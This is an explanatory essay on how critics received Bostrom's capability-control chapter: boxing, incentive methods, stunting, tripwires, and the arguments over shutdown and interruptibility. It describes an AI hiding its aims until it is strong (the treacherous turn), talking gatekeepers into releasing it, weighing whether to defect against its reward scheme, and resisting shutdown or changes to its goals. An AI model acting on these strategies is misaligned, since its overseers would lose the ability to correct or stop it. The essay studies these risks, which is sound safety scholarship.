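# How critics received the capability control chapter of Bostrom's Superintelligence, 2014 to 2018

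## What Bostrom's chapter on control proposed

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is about what could happen if people built machines much more intelligent than themselves. Bostrom, a philosopher, founded the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford and was its director at the time. He defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. He thinks its makers would find it hard to ensure that it acts as they intend, and he calls this the control problem. The book made the *New York Times* list of best-selling science books in August 2014, and Bill Gates recommended it the following year.

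In the eighteen pages of Chapter 9, "The control problem", Bostrom divides the possible ways to prevent harm from an AI into capability control, which limits what the AI can do, and motivation selection, which shapes its goals. About half the chapter covers capability control, under which he lists boxing, incentive methods, stunting and tripwires. He raises objections to all four and concedes some of the points that critics later made.

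### The assumptions behind the chapter

Bostrom assumes a particular kind of machine that arrives in a particular way, and he argues for both assumptions earlier in the book. In the preface he calls its arrival sometime this century "somewhat likely" but disclaims any precise forecast, and he does not claim that it is near.

Bostrom claims that takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, could be quick. Its speed rises with optimization power, the amount of skilled design effort that goes into improving the system, and falls with recalcitrance, the difficulty of each further improvement. At first, human engineers supply the effort. Once the system can do much of the work of improving itself, each gain in its ability adds to the effort behind the next, and the process accelerates unless recalcitrance rises just as steeply. He classes a takeoff lasting minutes, hours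 or days as fast and one lasting decades or centuries as slow. Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, likewise warned that control could pass from humans to machines quite suddenly.

If takeoff takes days and the leading project is months ahead of its nearest rival, the leader will complete its takeoff before any rival begins. That project, or its AI, might then hold a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to dominate the world. A hostile superintelligence with that advantage would stop people from replacing or correcting it. Much of the book's urgency comes from the resulting inference that developers must have a control method in place before the system becomes superintelligent, and that the method must work in the very first system to do so.

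Bostrom also assumes that agents with very different final goals would share certain intermediate ones, because these help with almost anything: staying in existence, keeping their goals unchanged, becoming smarter, improving their technology and acquiring resources. His stock example is an AI that manages a factory and has the goal of making paperclips. It has no ill will toward anyone, but it has a reason to resist a shutdown, since it cannot make paperclips while it is off. In his analysis, capping the goal at one million paperclips does not help, because a careful reasoner never becomes completely certain that it has made the full million. It can always raise its chance of success a little by counting again and by gathering more resources to count with. He allows that an AI might stop if it had a special kind of motivation system or a goal that penalised wide-ranging effects on the world.

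### Two agency problems

In economics, a principal–agent problem arises when one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) whose interests differ from its own and who knows things it does not. John Danaher, an academic who wrote a series of blog posts about the book in 2014, uses a house purchase to explain the idea in a post that the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) republished. The buyer cannot tell how many houses the agent looked at, and the agent, who will not live in the house, mostly wants the fee.

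Bostrom identifies two principal-agent problems in any project to build a superintelligence. The first is that the sponsor depends on scientists and programmers who may not serve its interests. This problem is old and has well-known remedies, such as background checks on key staff, version control for the software and independent auditors. These cost money and slow the work down, so he worries that a project in a close race will skimp on them. The second is that the developers depend on the AI they build, which may not serve their interests either. Bostrom thinks this problem has no established remedy, and he calls it the control problem.

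Engineers might hope to establish whether an AI is safe by keeping it in a secure setting until it has earned a good record. They usually learn whether a thing is safe by testing it in the laboratory and then in small field studies, and they release it gradually so that they can halt if something goes wrong.

Bostrom argues that developers could learn very little about an AI's aims from its record of good behaviour. An AI that shares their aims behaves well because it wants to, but one that has other aims and can plan also behaves well while it is weak, because misbehaviour would prompt the developers to shut it down or alter it. Such an AI makes what Bostrom calls the treacherous turn later, once it is too strong for anyone to resist and no longer needs to hide what it wants.

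The argument applies to a system that can already model its overseers and plan around them; a less capable one may misbehave in front of them. Bad behaviour caught early is still strong evidence of a problem, even though good behaviour is weak evidence of safety, so Bostrom can reject a clean record as grounds for release and still recommend, a few pages later, tests designed to catch a malfunctioning AI during development.

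### Boxing

Boxing, also called containment or confinement, means restricting the channels through which an AI can affect or learn about the outside world. Bostrom had already worked on the idea in a 2012 paper with Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg on controlling an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions. Armstrong's own *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* (2013) already separates capability control from motivational control. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy had also written about the confinement problem in a 2012 paper on "leakproofing" the singularity.

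Bostrom distinguishes physical containment, which limits what the machine can touch, from informational containment, which limits what it can communicate. For example, an AI might run on an isolated computer with no robot arms or network connection, where it can only answer typed questions, perhaps just with yes or no.

Bostrom sees several advantages in physical containment. It is easy to implement, works with many designs, including those built without safety in mind, and can be combined with most other methods. It may fail to ensure safety, but it is unlikely to cause a catastrophe that would not have happened anyway. He also sees two drawbacks: it makes the system less useful and can give developers false confidence. Engineers can overlook an unintended communication channel until someone points it out, and he says that after closing it they ought to wonder how many others they have missed.

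Bostrom's main reservation about boxing an AI is that a useful box needs someone outside it to read the output, and people are not secure systems when they face a far more capable persuader. Narrowing the output channel lowers this risk but does not remove it. Sealing the channel completely makes the AI useless, and even then the isolation ends once anyone observes the machine, because an AI that expected observers could shape what they see.

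The evidence that a boxed AI could talk its gatekeepers into releasing it was thin. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* cites informal role-plays in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, played the boxed AI and persuaded three of five gatekeepers to release him, although each would have earned ten dollars by refusing. Five games between volunteers with so little at stake cannot establish how trained staff would behave, but they do show that a gatekeeper's initial resolve is a poor guarantee, even against a human persuader.

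### Incentive methods

An incentive method arranges an AI's surroundings so that cooperating serves its own goals. Bostrom's example is a billionaire who endows a charitable foundation that becomes more powerful than she is. Even if its directors lose interest in her cause, the foundation will still obey the law and pay its staff acceptably, because it would suffer otherwise.

An AI that lives among other powerful actors might behave well because they could penalize it if it didn't. Bostrom's chief reservation about this approach is that it works only where there is a balance of power, since fines and lawsuits cannot restrain an agent with a decisive strategic advantage. If several AIs of comparable strength emerge, the peace may hold, but he still considers an AI that spends its share of the world's power on paperclips a wasted opportunity for the people who built it.

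Bostrom also describes a reward scheme that the project developing the AI would run itself. The developers give the AI the final goal of receiving "cryptographic reward tokens", secret number sequences that they generate in advance and can destroy at once if the AI tries to seize them. The AI's utility, the measure of how well an outcome satisfies its goal, has a maximum. The first token delivers 99% of that maximum and each later token delivers 99% of what remains, so after *n* tokens the AI has 1 − 0.01ⁿ of the maximum.

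If defecting carries at least a 2% risk of losing the next token, and with it the rest of the stream, while cooperating carries less than a 1% risk, then cooperating is worth more than 0.99 × 0.99, or 0.9801, of the remaining utility, even counting the next token alone. Defecting is worth at most 0.98, even if it would secure every later token for certain. Cooperating is slightly better, but only because distant rewards count for so little. The design gives them little weight so that the AI has almost nothing to gain from a long-term plot.

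Bostrom doubts that the AI would trust the arrangement. Operators may change their minds, raise their standards or become incapacitated, and the AI might consider these combined risks worse than the risk of trying to take over the reward mechanism. The arrangement also requires that people can tell whether the AI's results are good for them, and he does not assume they can. Bostrom acknowledges that the method is not purely capability control, since it begins by giving the AI a convenient final goal. Danaher, in his IEET post, found the category slightly confusing for a similar reason.

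The chapter's oddest proposal is a variant that Bostrom calls anthropic capture. An advanced civilisation could run many simulated worlds, and a young AI that uses only a small part of one planet's resources would take little computing power to simulate. Such an AI might therefore think it quite probable that it lives in a simulation whose operators reward cooperation.

Whether the thought that it may be in a simulation restrains an AI depends on the AI's goals. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible can set the idea aside, because its choices make an enormous difference if its world is real and very little if it is not. An AI that would be satisfied with forty-five paperclips has no such reason to discount the simulated worlds, and it may cooperate even when it has the power to take over the real one. The restraint therefore works, if at all, on AIs with modest goals and suitable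 beliefs about the simulators. Bostrom presents the simulation idea as a consideration that might make incentive methods more workable than they first appear, but Danaher counts it among Bostrom's reasons for doubting them.

### Stunting and tripwires

Stunting means limiting an AI's intellectual faculties or its access to information. Developers might run it on slow hardware, give it little memory, or load it only with facts about peptide chemistry.

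Bostrom's main objection to stunting is that an AI stunted too little may still be clever enough to find a way to make itself more intelligent, while one stunted too much is just ordinary software. Ordinary software is safe, but it doesn't help with the control problem, because another project's system will set off the intelligence explosion instead, perhaps a little later. He is especially wary of relying on limits to the AI's information, because a superintelligence might infer a great deal from material that looks meagre to its makers. Data about peptides, for example, also carries traces of the instruments that produced it and the science behind them. He does see a use for hardware limits during development, where they could slow the growth of an intermediate system and let the developers test it at several levels of ability.

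A tripwire is a check that shuts an AI down when it detects signs of danger. Unlike an incentive, it can work without the AI knowing about it. Bostrom describes tripwires that monitor an AI's behaviour, abilities or internal processes. Monitoring behaviour is the simplest. For example, developers could install a fake internet port in an AI that is supposed not to want internet access, and connect the port to a shutdown switch. They could also test the AI's abilities frequently and pause it if it improves faster than they expected. The most ambitious option is to inspect its internal processes for changes in its goals or a first intention to deceive. This requires a system whose workings people can read. Bostrom notes that some neural networks are too opaque for this, and suggests that this may be a reason to avoid them.

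Bostrom considers tripwires important during development but doubts that they could contain a full superintelligence, since nobody could be confident that it would not find a way around a human-made device. Even with a less capable system, a tripwire that works perfectly adds no safety if impatient managers simply switch the system back on after an alarm or make only a token change first. Its usefulness therefore also depends on how the sponsor and its staff respond under the pressure of a race.

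### How much weight Bostrom put on capability control

Bostrom gives his bluntest verdict on capability control at the opening of chapter 12, not in chapter 9. He calls it "at best, a temporary and auxiliary measure" and says that anyone who does not plan to confine a superintelligence permanently will have to learn how to shape its goals.

Bostrom's language in chapter 9 is milder. He advises readers to treat physical confinement as icing on the cake, allows some forms of stunting as auxiliary methods, and calls tripwires a temporary safeguard. In the synopsis, he declines to rank the eight methods from both families. He reasons that a fairly insecure method may still be worth having if it is easy to add to others, while a strong one may be a bad choice if it rules out other safeguards. The two chapters are consistent, but someone who read only the earlier one could see a list of options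 and miss how firmly Bostrom treats half of them as secondary.

Bostrom also sees problems with motivation selection. Direct specification, which means writing explicit rules or values into the AI, faces obstacles that he says may be impossible to overcome. Indirect normativity means giving the AI a procedure for working out the right values. He considers this very important but postpones most of the detail to chapter 13. Augmentation starts from a mind whose motives are already acceptable, such as a human one, so it does not apply to an AI built from scratch. The remaining method, domesticity, tries to give an AI modest goals and a narrow scope of action. Bostrom thinks it combines naturally with boxing, and developers using both would try to build an AI that cannot leave its box and would not want to. Capability control would then be a backup in case the work on motives has gone wrong,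 which is a more useful role than the word "temporary" suggests.

### Who responded, and when

Most of the published response concerned the book as a whole. It came out in Britain in July 2014 and in the United States that September, as *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?* (Chen, 2014) noted. The *Guardian* and the *Financial Times* reviewed it in July, and the *Economist* and the *Telegraph* in August. Ronald Bailey's *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?* followed in *Reason* in September. Academic journals, including *Philosophy*, began publishing reviews in the summer of 2015. A late review, also titled *Superintelligence* (Gillis, 2018), appeared in December 2018.

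The few discussions of chapter 9 itself came early. Danaher's post appeared in August 2014. In December, Katja Grace devoted a week of an online reading group to the chapter's pages on capability control. In her post for that week, *Superintelligence 13*, she summarised the methods and remarked that several seem only to stall a superintelligence. She also quoted two sceptics: the science writer Brian Clegg, who had reviewed the book mostly favourably, and Kevin Kelly, whose remarks were about AI in general.

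The later technical paper *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) reproduces Bostrom's two families and eight methods in a table, then argues that strict containment is impossible in principle. In technical papers from 2016 and 2017, James Babcock, János Kramár and Yampolskiy instead treated containment as an engineering problem.

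## The view that limiting an AI only buys time

The readers who followed chapter 9 most closely accepted Bostrom's list of methods but doubted that the methods could do much more than delay the danger. Two of them, John Danaher and Katja Grace, wrote about the chapter itself. Grace did so in the reading group she ran for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI safety. Paul Thorn, a philosopher at Heinrich Heine University in Düsseldorf, covered chapters 9 and 10 in one paragraph of a review published in the journal *Minds and Machines* in June 2015.

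Bostrom largely agreed with these critics. In Hot Air's *How to create super-intelligent machines that won't kill us* (2015), an excerpt from a news report, he says that limits on an AI's abilities could help early in development, but that nobody can expect to keep a superintelligence confined "forever, or even for a short time". If he is right, limiting an AI gains developers time only while it is weaker than a superintelligence.

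### Danaher's assessment

Danaher starts from a simple model of an AI. A sensor takes in information, a processor transforms it, and an actuator uses the result to do anything from displaying text on a screen to trading shares. An AI with high intelligence, the right information and many actuators would have the power to do great harm, whether or not it wanted to. Boxing restricts what passes through the sensor and the actuator, while stunting mostly weakens the processor.

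Danaher's IEET post on boxing repeats Bostrom's worry about overlooked channels. After describing one such channel, Danaher asks how many readers had already thought of it. He also points out that some sponsors and developers may refuse to accept the loss of usefulness that comes with a box. If they don't use the box, it can't delay anything. Grace's notes list a stronger kind of box as a topic for further research, citing a proposal by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano to use cryptography to keep a program from interacting with its surroundings.

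Danaher compares incentive methods to raising a child. Parents cannot choose a child's innate qualities, but they can arrange its surroundings so that it has to behave acceptably to get what it wants. He sets aside the versions in which an AI grows up among people or must cooperate with other AIs, and concentrates on reward tokens because he finds them the most interesting. He notes that stunting an AI by restricting its data overlaps with informational containment, and adds that a sufficiently intelligent system might deduce a good deal from very little data.

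Nearly all the objections in Danaher's post on capability control are Bostrom's own. Grace remarked in *Superintelligence 14*, her post for the following week, that Danaher's piece on motivation selection mostly summarises and clarifies the chapter, and the same is true of this one. Danaher's agreement is therefore weak evidence that the objections are sound, but it does show that a careful reader outside Bostrom's circle could follow the reasoning and find no obvious flaw.

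Danaher's one general observation of his own in the IEET post is that, if Bostrom is right, people should be "plagued by doubts" about what an advanced AI might do. Most of the objections depend on the possibility that a much cleverer mind will notice something its makers missed. Nobody can rule that out for a superintelligence, but it is less worrying in a system only slightly more capable than its overseers. Danaher comes close to this distinction only when he describes tripwires as particularly useful during development.

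### The stalling argument

Grace's main contribution, in *Superintelligence 13*, is to ask what developers should do with a bad AI once they have it under control. It seems to her that boxing, stunting and tripwires only stall a superintelligence, because none of them lets people safely use its full capacity. Meanwhile other developers keep working, and as soon as one of them is less careful, an unconstrained AI overtakes the constrained one. The first team's caution has then only postponed the problem. She compares capability control to slowing down AI research, which helps in the short term while people look for better solutions.

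The argument would hold even if a team confined its AI perfectly, because the danger comes from a machine that somebody else built. That danger depends on how far the cautious team's constraints reduce its AI's abilities, how many other teams are close behind, and whether the cautious team can make use of its lead.

Grace does not apply this criticism to incentive methods, and she does not say why. A plausible reason is that a reliable incentive scheme would let an AI apply all its abilities to the developers' projects, so the developers would not have to give up their lead to be safe.

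Two commenters on *Superintelligence 13* strengthened her premise that somebody will be careless. One, a political scientist, objected to how often other commenters wrote about what "we" should do with an AI. The political scientist wrote that politics always involves several sides with incomplete information and partly conflicting aims, and that even a single country has security agencies that keep secrets from one another and compete for funding. Some of these groups would take fewer precautions than others, even if none of them meant to evade the controls.

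The other reader argued that capability control could encourage carelessness. Boxing and stunting leave a gap, which the reader called a capability overhang, between what the controlled AI achieves and what it could achieve without the controls. If one team succeeds with a controlled AI, a rival team may conclude that the controls were stricter than necessary and build a slightly less constrained version to get ahead. A third team may then do the same to the second, and so on until someone builds an unsafe system. On this account, a successful demonstration of a boxed AI would shorten the delay that boxing was meant to provide. The reader conceded that the problem would disappear if all researchers agreed about the control problem or if someone forced them to coordinate, but doubted that either would happen.

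Neither Grace nor her readers estimate how long the delay might last. Bostrom's assumptions suggest an upper limit, because a leading project that limits its AI can stay ahead only as long as its original lead lasts. If it is months ahead of its rivals, as he thinks possible, it has at most months to do something useful with its confined AI, and if they are only weeks behind, the delay hardly matters.

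### Useful work from a constrained AI

Grace thought her own argument might be too pessimistic, because a constrained AI, approached in the right way, might be almost as useful as an unconstrained one that shared its makers' goals. Failing that, it might at least help people reach a more stable situation. A short lead would then be considerably more valuable, because a team could use a boxed system to solve part of the control problem or help governments detect dangerous projects, rather than only delaying an unsafe AI built by somebody else.

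In support, Grace cited Christiano's scheme for safely using an unfriendly AI on some kinds of problem, and general methods for getting useful work from adversarial agents, which both of them had blogged about. *How to buy a truth from a liar* describes such a method for human advisers. A buyer wants the answer to a question, and the adviser has relevant evidence but can't be relied on to present all of it. The buyer pays each time new evidence changes the buyer's mind. If the buyer is left with the wrong answer, the adviser can earn another payment by producing the missing evidence, and so has a financial reason to continue until the buyer has the right one. The adviser need not share or even understand the buyer's values, and the method seems to work for questions about what ought to be done as well as questions of fact.

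The adviser, however, has to trust the buyer. A dishonest buyer could be convinced by the evidence but deny it to avoid the fee. The proposed remedy is for the buyer to commit in advance to acting, or betting, on their stated belief when the period ends, which would make it expensive to pretend to hold a false belief.

The method suits Grace's purpose because it gets honest results from an agent with different aims, but it is much less reliable with a superintelligence. The buyer must be able to check that each piece of evidence is genuine and judge correctly what it implies, and Bostrom's main worry about boxing was that people judge poorly when a far more capable persuader is talking to them. The adviser must also have no better option than the fee. These conditions are more plausible for a moderately capable AI working on problems whose answers people can verify.

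Some readers of *Superintelligence 14* also raised a moral difficulty. While they were discussing whether it would be wrong to create a being that wants to serve people, one asked whether it would not be worse to create a being that does not want to serve them and then force it to. If such systems can have interests that matter morally, confining one and extracting work from it raises a moral problem that a purely strategic argument for delay leaves out.

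### Whether an AI would trust a promised reward

Trust is also the main difficulty with Bostrom's reward tokens, since the AI may doubt that its operators will keep providing them. The scheme could therefore produce the behaviour it was meant to prevent. Danaher warns in his IEET post that an AI with this doubt may take precautions to secure its reward, and that those precautions may threaten human existence.

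Grace listed one part of Bostrom's scheme, the steep discounting of later rewards, among the subjects that deserved a closer investigation.

Suppose, for illustration, an AI earns 1 unit of reward each day, starting today, for as long as it cooperates. If it defects, it gives up all the daily rewards and has a 0.5 chance of collecting 1,000 units after 30 days. Its daily discount factor, *δ*, is how much it values a reward due tomorrow relative to the same reward today. If *δ* is 0.99, a unit due tomorrow is worth 0.99 of a unit today, and a unit due in two days is worth 0.99², or about 0.98.

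The value of cooperating is the sum 1 + *δ* + *δ*² + …, which equals 1/(1 − *δ*). The value of defecting is 0.5 × 1,000 × *δ*³⁰, or 500*δ*³⁰.

| Daily discount factor | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting | Better choice for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 1,000 | about 485 | Cooperate |
| 0.99 | 100 | about 370 | Defect |
| 0.87 | about 7.7 | about 7.7 | Nearly equal |
| 0.5 | 2 | about 0.0000005 | Cooperate |

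With a daily discount factor of 0.99, the AI is patient enough to wait a month for a large prize, so it defects. At 0.5, the prize's value to the AI halves with each day of waiting and is almost nothing after 30 days. The AI then prefers its daily rewards, worth 2 units in total, even though the prize is a thousand times the daily reward.

In the top row, an extremely patient AI also cooperates, but only because the daily pay never ends while the prize is a single payment. If successful defection instead brought a permanent income of more than 2 units a day, a sufficiently patient AI would always defect. That is closer to what Bostrom fears, since an AI that controlled its own reward could go on rewarding itself indefinitely. Developers therefore could not rely on extreme patience to keep an AI cooperating.

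Steep discounting also weakens the trust objection. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 1% chance each day that its operators will permanently stop paying it. At a discount factor of 0.99, this doubt cuts the value of cooperating from 100 to about 50 and makes defection even more attractive. At a discount factor of 0.5, it cuts the value only from 2 to about 1.98. An AI that hardly cares about next month has little reason to worry about a change of management then, though it would still care a great deal about a broken promise tomorrow.

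Discounting deters slow plots much better than fast ones, a weakness of the example that the table does not show. If the 1,000 units arrived after seven days instead of 30, defecting at a discount factor of 0.5 would be worth about 3.9, almost twice as much as cooperating. Cooperating is worth more only if the prize is at least eight days away, and a system that thinks much faster than people might not need that long. Bostrom's tokens deal with this by capping the AI's utility, so that even an immediate prize cannot be worth much more than the next token.

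This assumes that the AI wants only the payments, values them as the formula describes, and continues to do so as it becomes more intelligent. Developers who could reliably build such an AI would already have solved part of the problem of shaping its motives. An AI that also cared even slightly about something in the distant future might defect for the sake of it.

An AI that halves the value of a reward every day would also have almost no incentive to work on a year-long project that is rewarded only at the end. The operators would have to reward it for small steps, so they would need to recognise progress. Bostrom already doubted that they could judge an AI's results, and frequent rewards would require them to do so every day, often from unfinished work.

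A reader of *Superintelligence 13* suggested a related design with no reward tokens. The programmers would tell the AI to stop and wait for instructions as soon as it was 99.95% sure it had improved some objective by 1%. They would inspect the result, then allow another step or alter the system. Since the AI would care only about the current step, the reader saw no reason for it to plan ahead or resist stopping.

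Others replied that a small step in the objective can produce a large step in behaviour. A harmless method, such as simply making paperclips, may work best up to a certain level of production, beyond which a dangerous method works better. If that level falls between two checks, the programmers will see nothing wrong at any check before it. They would therefore have to examine the strategies the AI was considering as well as its output, and frequent human review would slow the system down. A rival that skipped the reviews would move faster, so Grace's stalling argument would apply to this proposal too.

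### How far to stunt an AI

Danaher repeats, without disputing it, Bostrom's point that an AI stunted too little is unsafe and one stunted too much is useless. The range of stunting that is both safe and useful may therefore be narrow, but it need not be empty, and neither Danaher nor Bostrom offers a way to measure it.

Grace asked her group whether the target becomes easier or harder to hit when an AI has many separate abilities, each of which may be strong or weak. One reader answered that adjusting a mind selectively becomes harder. The reader argued that a stimulant that speeds up the whole brain has many unwanted effects, while a tranquilliser dependably slows everything down. A stroke destroys some parts of the brain but leaves others able to work around the damage. The reader concluded that developers should slow the communication between an AI's parts and, if necessary, shut down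 the whole system, instead of disabling particular skills.

Another reader thought that an AI's many abilities would give developers many useful ways to control it. They could limit its memory, speed or knowledge separately for each subject and keep a list of forbidden topics, including weapons, genetics and computer programming. The resulting AI would know too little about modern technology to be dangerous but might make an excellent service robot, and developers could shorten the list as their confidence grew. A third reader doubted that developers could keep a general intelligence from learning to program, since understanding structured procedures is probably part of general intelligence.

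These comments come from anonymous readers, none of whom had tested anything, but they point to two uses of stunting. A service robot that cannot do science might be safe and commercially valuable, but it would not stop a rival from building a more capable system. A stunted AI meant to help developers with the control problem would have to reason well about computers and minds, and these abilities are among those the developers would most want to restrict.

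One commenter thought it was too early to judge stunting and tripwires because nobody had yet written engineering specifications for them. As a start, the commenter suggested running a system a hundred times more slowly than a human brain while developers tested it, and placing it in a game world to see whether it became threatening. The developers would redesign the system if it behaved badly, but good behaviour would not be enough to justify release. A separate team would assess the risk, and the developers could not move to the next stage until the estimated probability of danger was low enough, perhaps below one in a million.

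The proposal fits Bostrom's view that stunting and tripwires are most useful during development. Its weak point is the threshold, because a team would need an enormous amount of relevant experience to justify a figure like one in a million. If an AI can hide its aims, even a long series of clean tests would not provide that experience.

### Anthropic capture

Bostrom suggested that an AI might cooperate because it suspects it is living in a simulation, an idea he called "anthropic capture". A reader of *Superintelligence 13* asked why this should be more likely than "misanthropic capture". An AI that wants to please the people running its simulation has no reason to assume that they share the values of the people it meets inside. They might reward it for cooperating with its developers, or for doing something its developers would hate.

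Another reader argued that an AI would have better reason than a human to take the simulation idea seriously. It would know that it runs on code, whereas people are unsure whether a computer could produce their experience. It might soon be able to build such simulations itself. It might also have a better idea of whether advanced civilisations would want to run them, since it could examine its own motives. The reader was surprised that safety researchers had written so little about what an AI would do if it put the probability of being in a simulation at 25%, 50% or 75%.

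Even if this is correct, it does not address the misanthropic possibility. The three reasons would make an AI more confident that somebody is watching, but would give it no information about what the watcher wants. If the AI believed more strongly that it was in a simulation, its behaviour could therefore depend more on a guess that its developers can neither predict nor correct. The objection is a reason for developers not to count on the idea, even as an aid to other incentive methods.

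### What developers would do with the time

If capability control buys time, its value depends on what people can do with that time. In his review, *Nick Bostrom, Superintelligence*, Thorn accepts Bostrom's argument that various forms of capability control may fail, and agrees that developers should therefore combine them with measures to make the AI care about human interests. He names only boxing and tripwires and does not assess them separately. Elsewhere he argues that, other things being equal, researchers should work in a way that favours a slow takeoff, because this would give people a chance to influence the system's goals and character or to stop the process.

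It is uncertain whether extra time would be enough to get an AI's goals right. In *Superintelligence 14*, Grace notes that the well-known examples of badly specified goals, such as a galaxy full of paperclips, show only that a few people thinking part-time have not found a flawless specification. She asks what a thousand researchers might manage in a decade, and whether the millionth most obvious attempt would be nearly as bad as the first twenty. If steady work produces steady improvement, even a few years' delay is valuable. She also mentions the opposing view that human values are fragile, so a specification with one small error may be almost worthless, like a phone number with one wrong digit. On that view, a delay that ends before the work is finished gains very little.

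Danaher was not confident about motivation selection either. His next post on Philosophical Disquisitions, *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (2014), gives the example of a robot that must not allow people to come to harm and decides to put everyone into a coma. He thinks an AI with modest goals would be safe only if its idea of a small effect on the world matched ours. He also has doubts about taking a kind person and making them more intelligent, since the process might corrupt their character or lead a perfectly rational mind to conclude that humanity should not exist. So although he was dissatisfied with capability control, he did not conclude that developers could manage without it.

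Thorn also argues that an AI could want the best for humanity and still be radically wrong about the state of the world if it had a poor criterion for what counts as evidence. Bostrom assumes that a superintelligence would start with some prior probabilities and revise them by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in. Mathematical results show that, under certain conditions, agents with somewhat different priors reach the same conclusions once they have seen enough varied evidence. Bostrom infers that it may be easier to give an AI sound beliefs than suitable goals. Thorn replies that Bostrom seems to have overlooked the AI's need for a criterion of evidence.

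This supports an argument for boxing, though Thorn does not make it. Developers who believed they had got an AI's goals right would still have a reason to limit what it could do while they checked its judgement. The limits would protect against mistaken beliefs as well as hostile aims.

In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, Brundage (2015) made a more practical complaint about the book's control proposals as a whole. He valued Bostrom's explanation of why many appealing ideas would not work, but thought none of the better ones was detailed enough to implement soon. He also found little in the book about how to moderate competition between projects. Bostrom recommends collaboration but, Brundage noted, does not explain how to get rival companies to invest in one another or make engineers more conscious of safety. Without such an arrangement, a team that limits its own AI cannot make its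 competitors wait.

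## The view that people could always switch the machine off

Some readers thought Bostrom had made control look harder than it is, because people could turn off a misbehaving machine and repair it, as they already do. Both sceptics whom Grace quoted in *Superintelligence 13*, Brian Clegg and the technology writer Kevin Kelly, took this view, although neither was discussing chapter 9 itself and Kelly's essay never mentions Bostrom.

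### Cutting the power

In his July 2014 review, Clegg thought that anyone trying to build an AI ought to read the book, but he complained that Bostrom had more or less assumed that nobody could contain a superintelligence. He granted that Bostrom put some effort into the point, but wanted more thought about basics such as pulling the plug by hand and, if necessary, shutting down the power station that supplies the AI.

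Clegg also doubted that a superintelligence would rapidly improve itself. He suspected that none of the million most intelligent people on earth could design a very powerful computer at the component level, so a machine might be superintelligent and still be bad at this task. If he is right, people would have much longer to notice a problem and switch the machine off than in Bostrom's fast takeoff scenario.

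Kelly was answering the computer scientist Jaron Lanier. Lanier had argued in *The Myth Of AI* (2014), a talk on the website Edge, that AI techniques were useful but the mythology around them was destructive. The editor's introduction named *Superintelligence* as one source of the debate. Kelly reported in *Why I Don’t Worry About a Super AI*, on his blog The Technium, that he had asked AI researchers whether performance was improving exponentially. They could point to exponential growth in inputs, such as processors and data, but not in the resulting intelligence, which nobody had a way to measure. He concluded that people had decades to correct their AIs.

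Kelly called the fear that AIs will make terrible decisions "an engineering problem". He argued that if people dislike an AI's decisions, they will change its algorithms, as they correct other mistakes. He found it hard to imagine how an AI could lock its makers out. In his view, engineers would have no reason to build a system that nobody could alter, since it would be impractical even for someone with bad intentions, and making it impossible to hack would be extremely difficult. An AI might lock people out on its own initiative, but Kelly thought it just as likely to let anyone change it.

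Together, the two writers make a stronger case than either does alone. An AI needs electricity, and people can interrupt the supply at several points. It would also descend from a long line of systems that engineers had repeatedly repaired, and the engineers would keep their access to each new version because they need it for their work. The philosopher Nicholas Agar made a more general argument in *Don’t worry about superintelligence*, a direct reply to Bostrom. He distinguishes unsolved problems that people can rationally expect to solve from those they cannot, and puts unfriendly superintelligence in the first group. He accepts that some risk remains, but thinks that fear of a very improbable disaster should not delay the benefits of AI.

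### Why a machine might protect itself

On 18 November 2014, four days after Edge published Lanier's talk, MIRI replied to Kelly and others in *Three misconceptions in Edge.org’s conversation on “The Myth of AI”*. Drawing on chapter 7 of *Superintelligence*, it argued that an AI would have a reason to resist outside changes to its goals, even if it was not selfish and nobody had programmed it to resist, because keeping its goals unchanged would help it achieve almost any of them.

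One of Kelly's own examples is hard to reconcile with his claim that an unalterable program would bring an AI no clear advantage. He observed that people cannot easily rewrite the basic workings of their minds, and suggested that evolution had made this difficult because being able to do so was a disadvantage. He allowed that AIs might need the same protection.

The argument also applies to shutdown, as Bostrom's paperclip example showed. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made the same point with a robot sent to fetch coffee, which would have a reason to avoid being switched off because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead."

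Kelly had also written that, as far as he could tell, AIs had not yet made a decision their creators regretted. MIRI mentioned the automated trading programs that nearly bankrupted the firm Knight Capital faster than any human could react. The case shows that a program can do damage before people can correct it, but not that it will resist correction.

Another difficulty with Clegg's power station is that somebody has to decide to shut it down. If an AI behaves well until it is strong, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn, nobody will see a reason to do so in time. Waiting could also make a shutdown far more harmful. One reader of *Superintelligence 13* imagined stopping a runaway AI by switching off every computer and network in a worldwide blackout lasting several days. The reader expected large companies to go bankrupt, a depression to last for years and millions of people to die. On this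 account, people could cut the power, as Clegg says, but they might hesitate for too long.

None of this establishes that an AI could keep people from the switch, though it may have a motive to do so. Bostrom assumes that it has the means, in the form of a decisive strategic advantage. Clegg's advice remains sensible for a system without that advantage.

A machine's motive for resisting shutdown was easier to study. In a footnote to its reply, MIRI had allowed one exception, that an AI might accept changes from someone it strongly trusted and expected to make them better than it could, but added that a superhuman AI would not see humans that way. In 2016, two groups of researchers examined mathematically whether a machine could have no reason to interfere with its off switch.

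### Safely interruptible agents

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), by Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's at the Future of Humanity Institute, describes a warehouse robot trained by reinforcement learning, which means it learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and whenever the robot is out in the rain, a person shuts it down and carries it inside, so it gets no reward. Ignoring the time it takes to go out, carrying boxes now brings an average reward of 0.5. The robot therefore learns to stay indoors, although its owner considers carrying boxes more important. By the same process, a robot might learn to disable the button that stops it.

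An agent is safely interruptible if interruptions do not change what it eventually learns to do. Even after many interruptions, it should behave as if nobody will ever interrupt it again. To achieve this, Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour, as if it had chosen to stop, rather than as an event in its environment.

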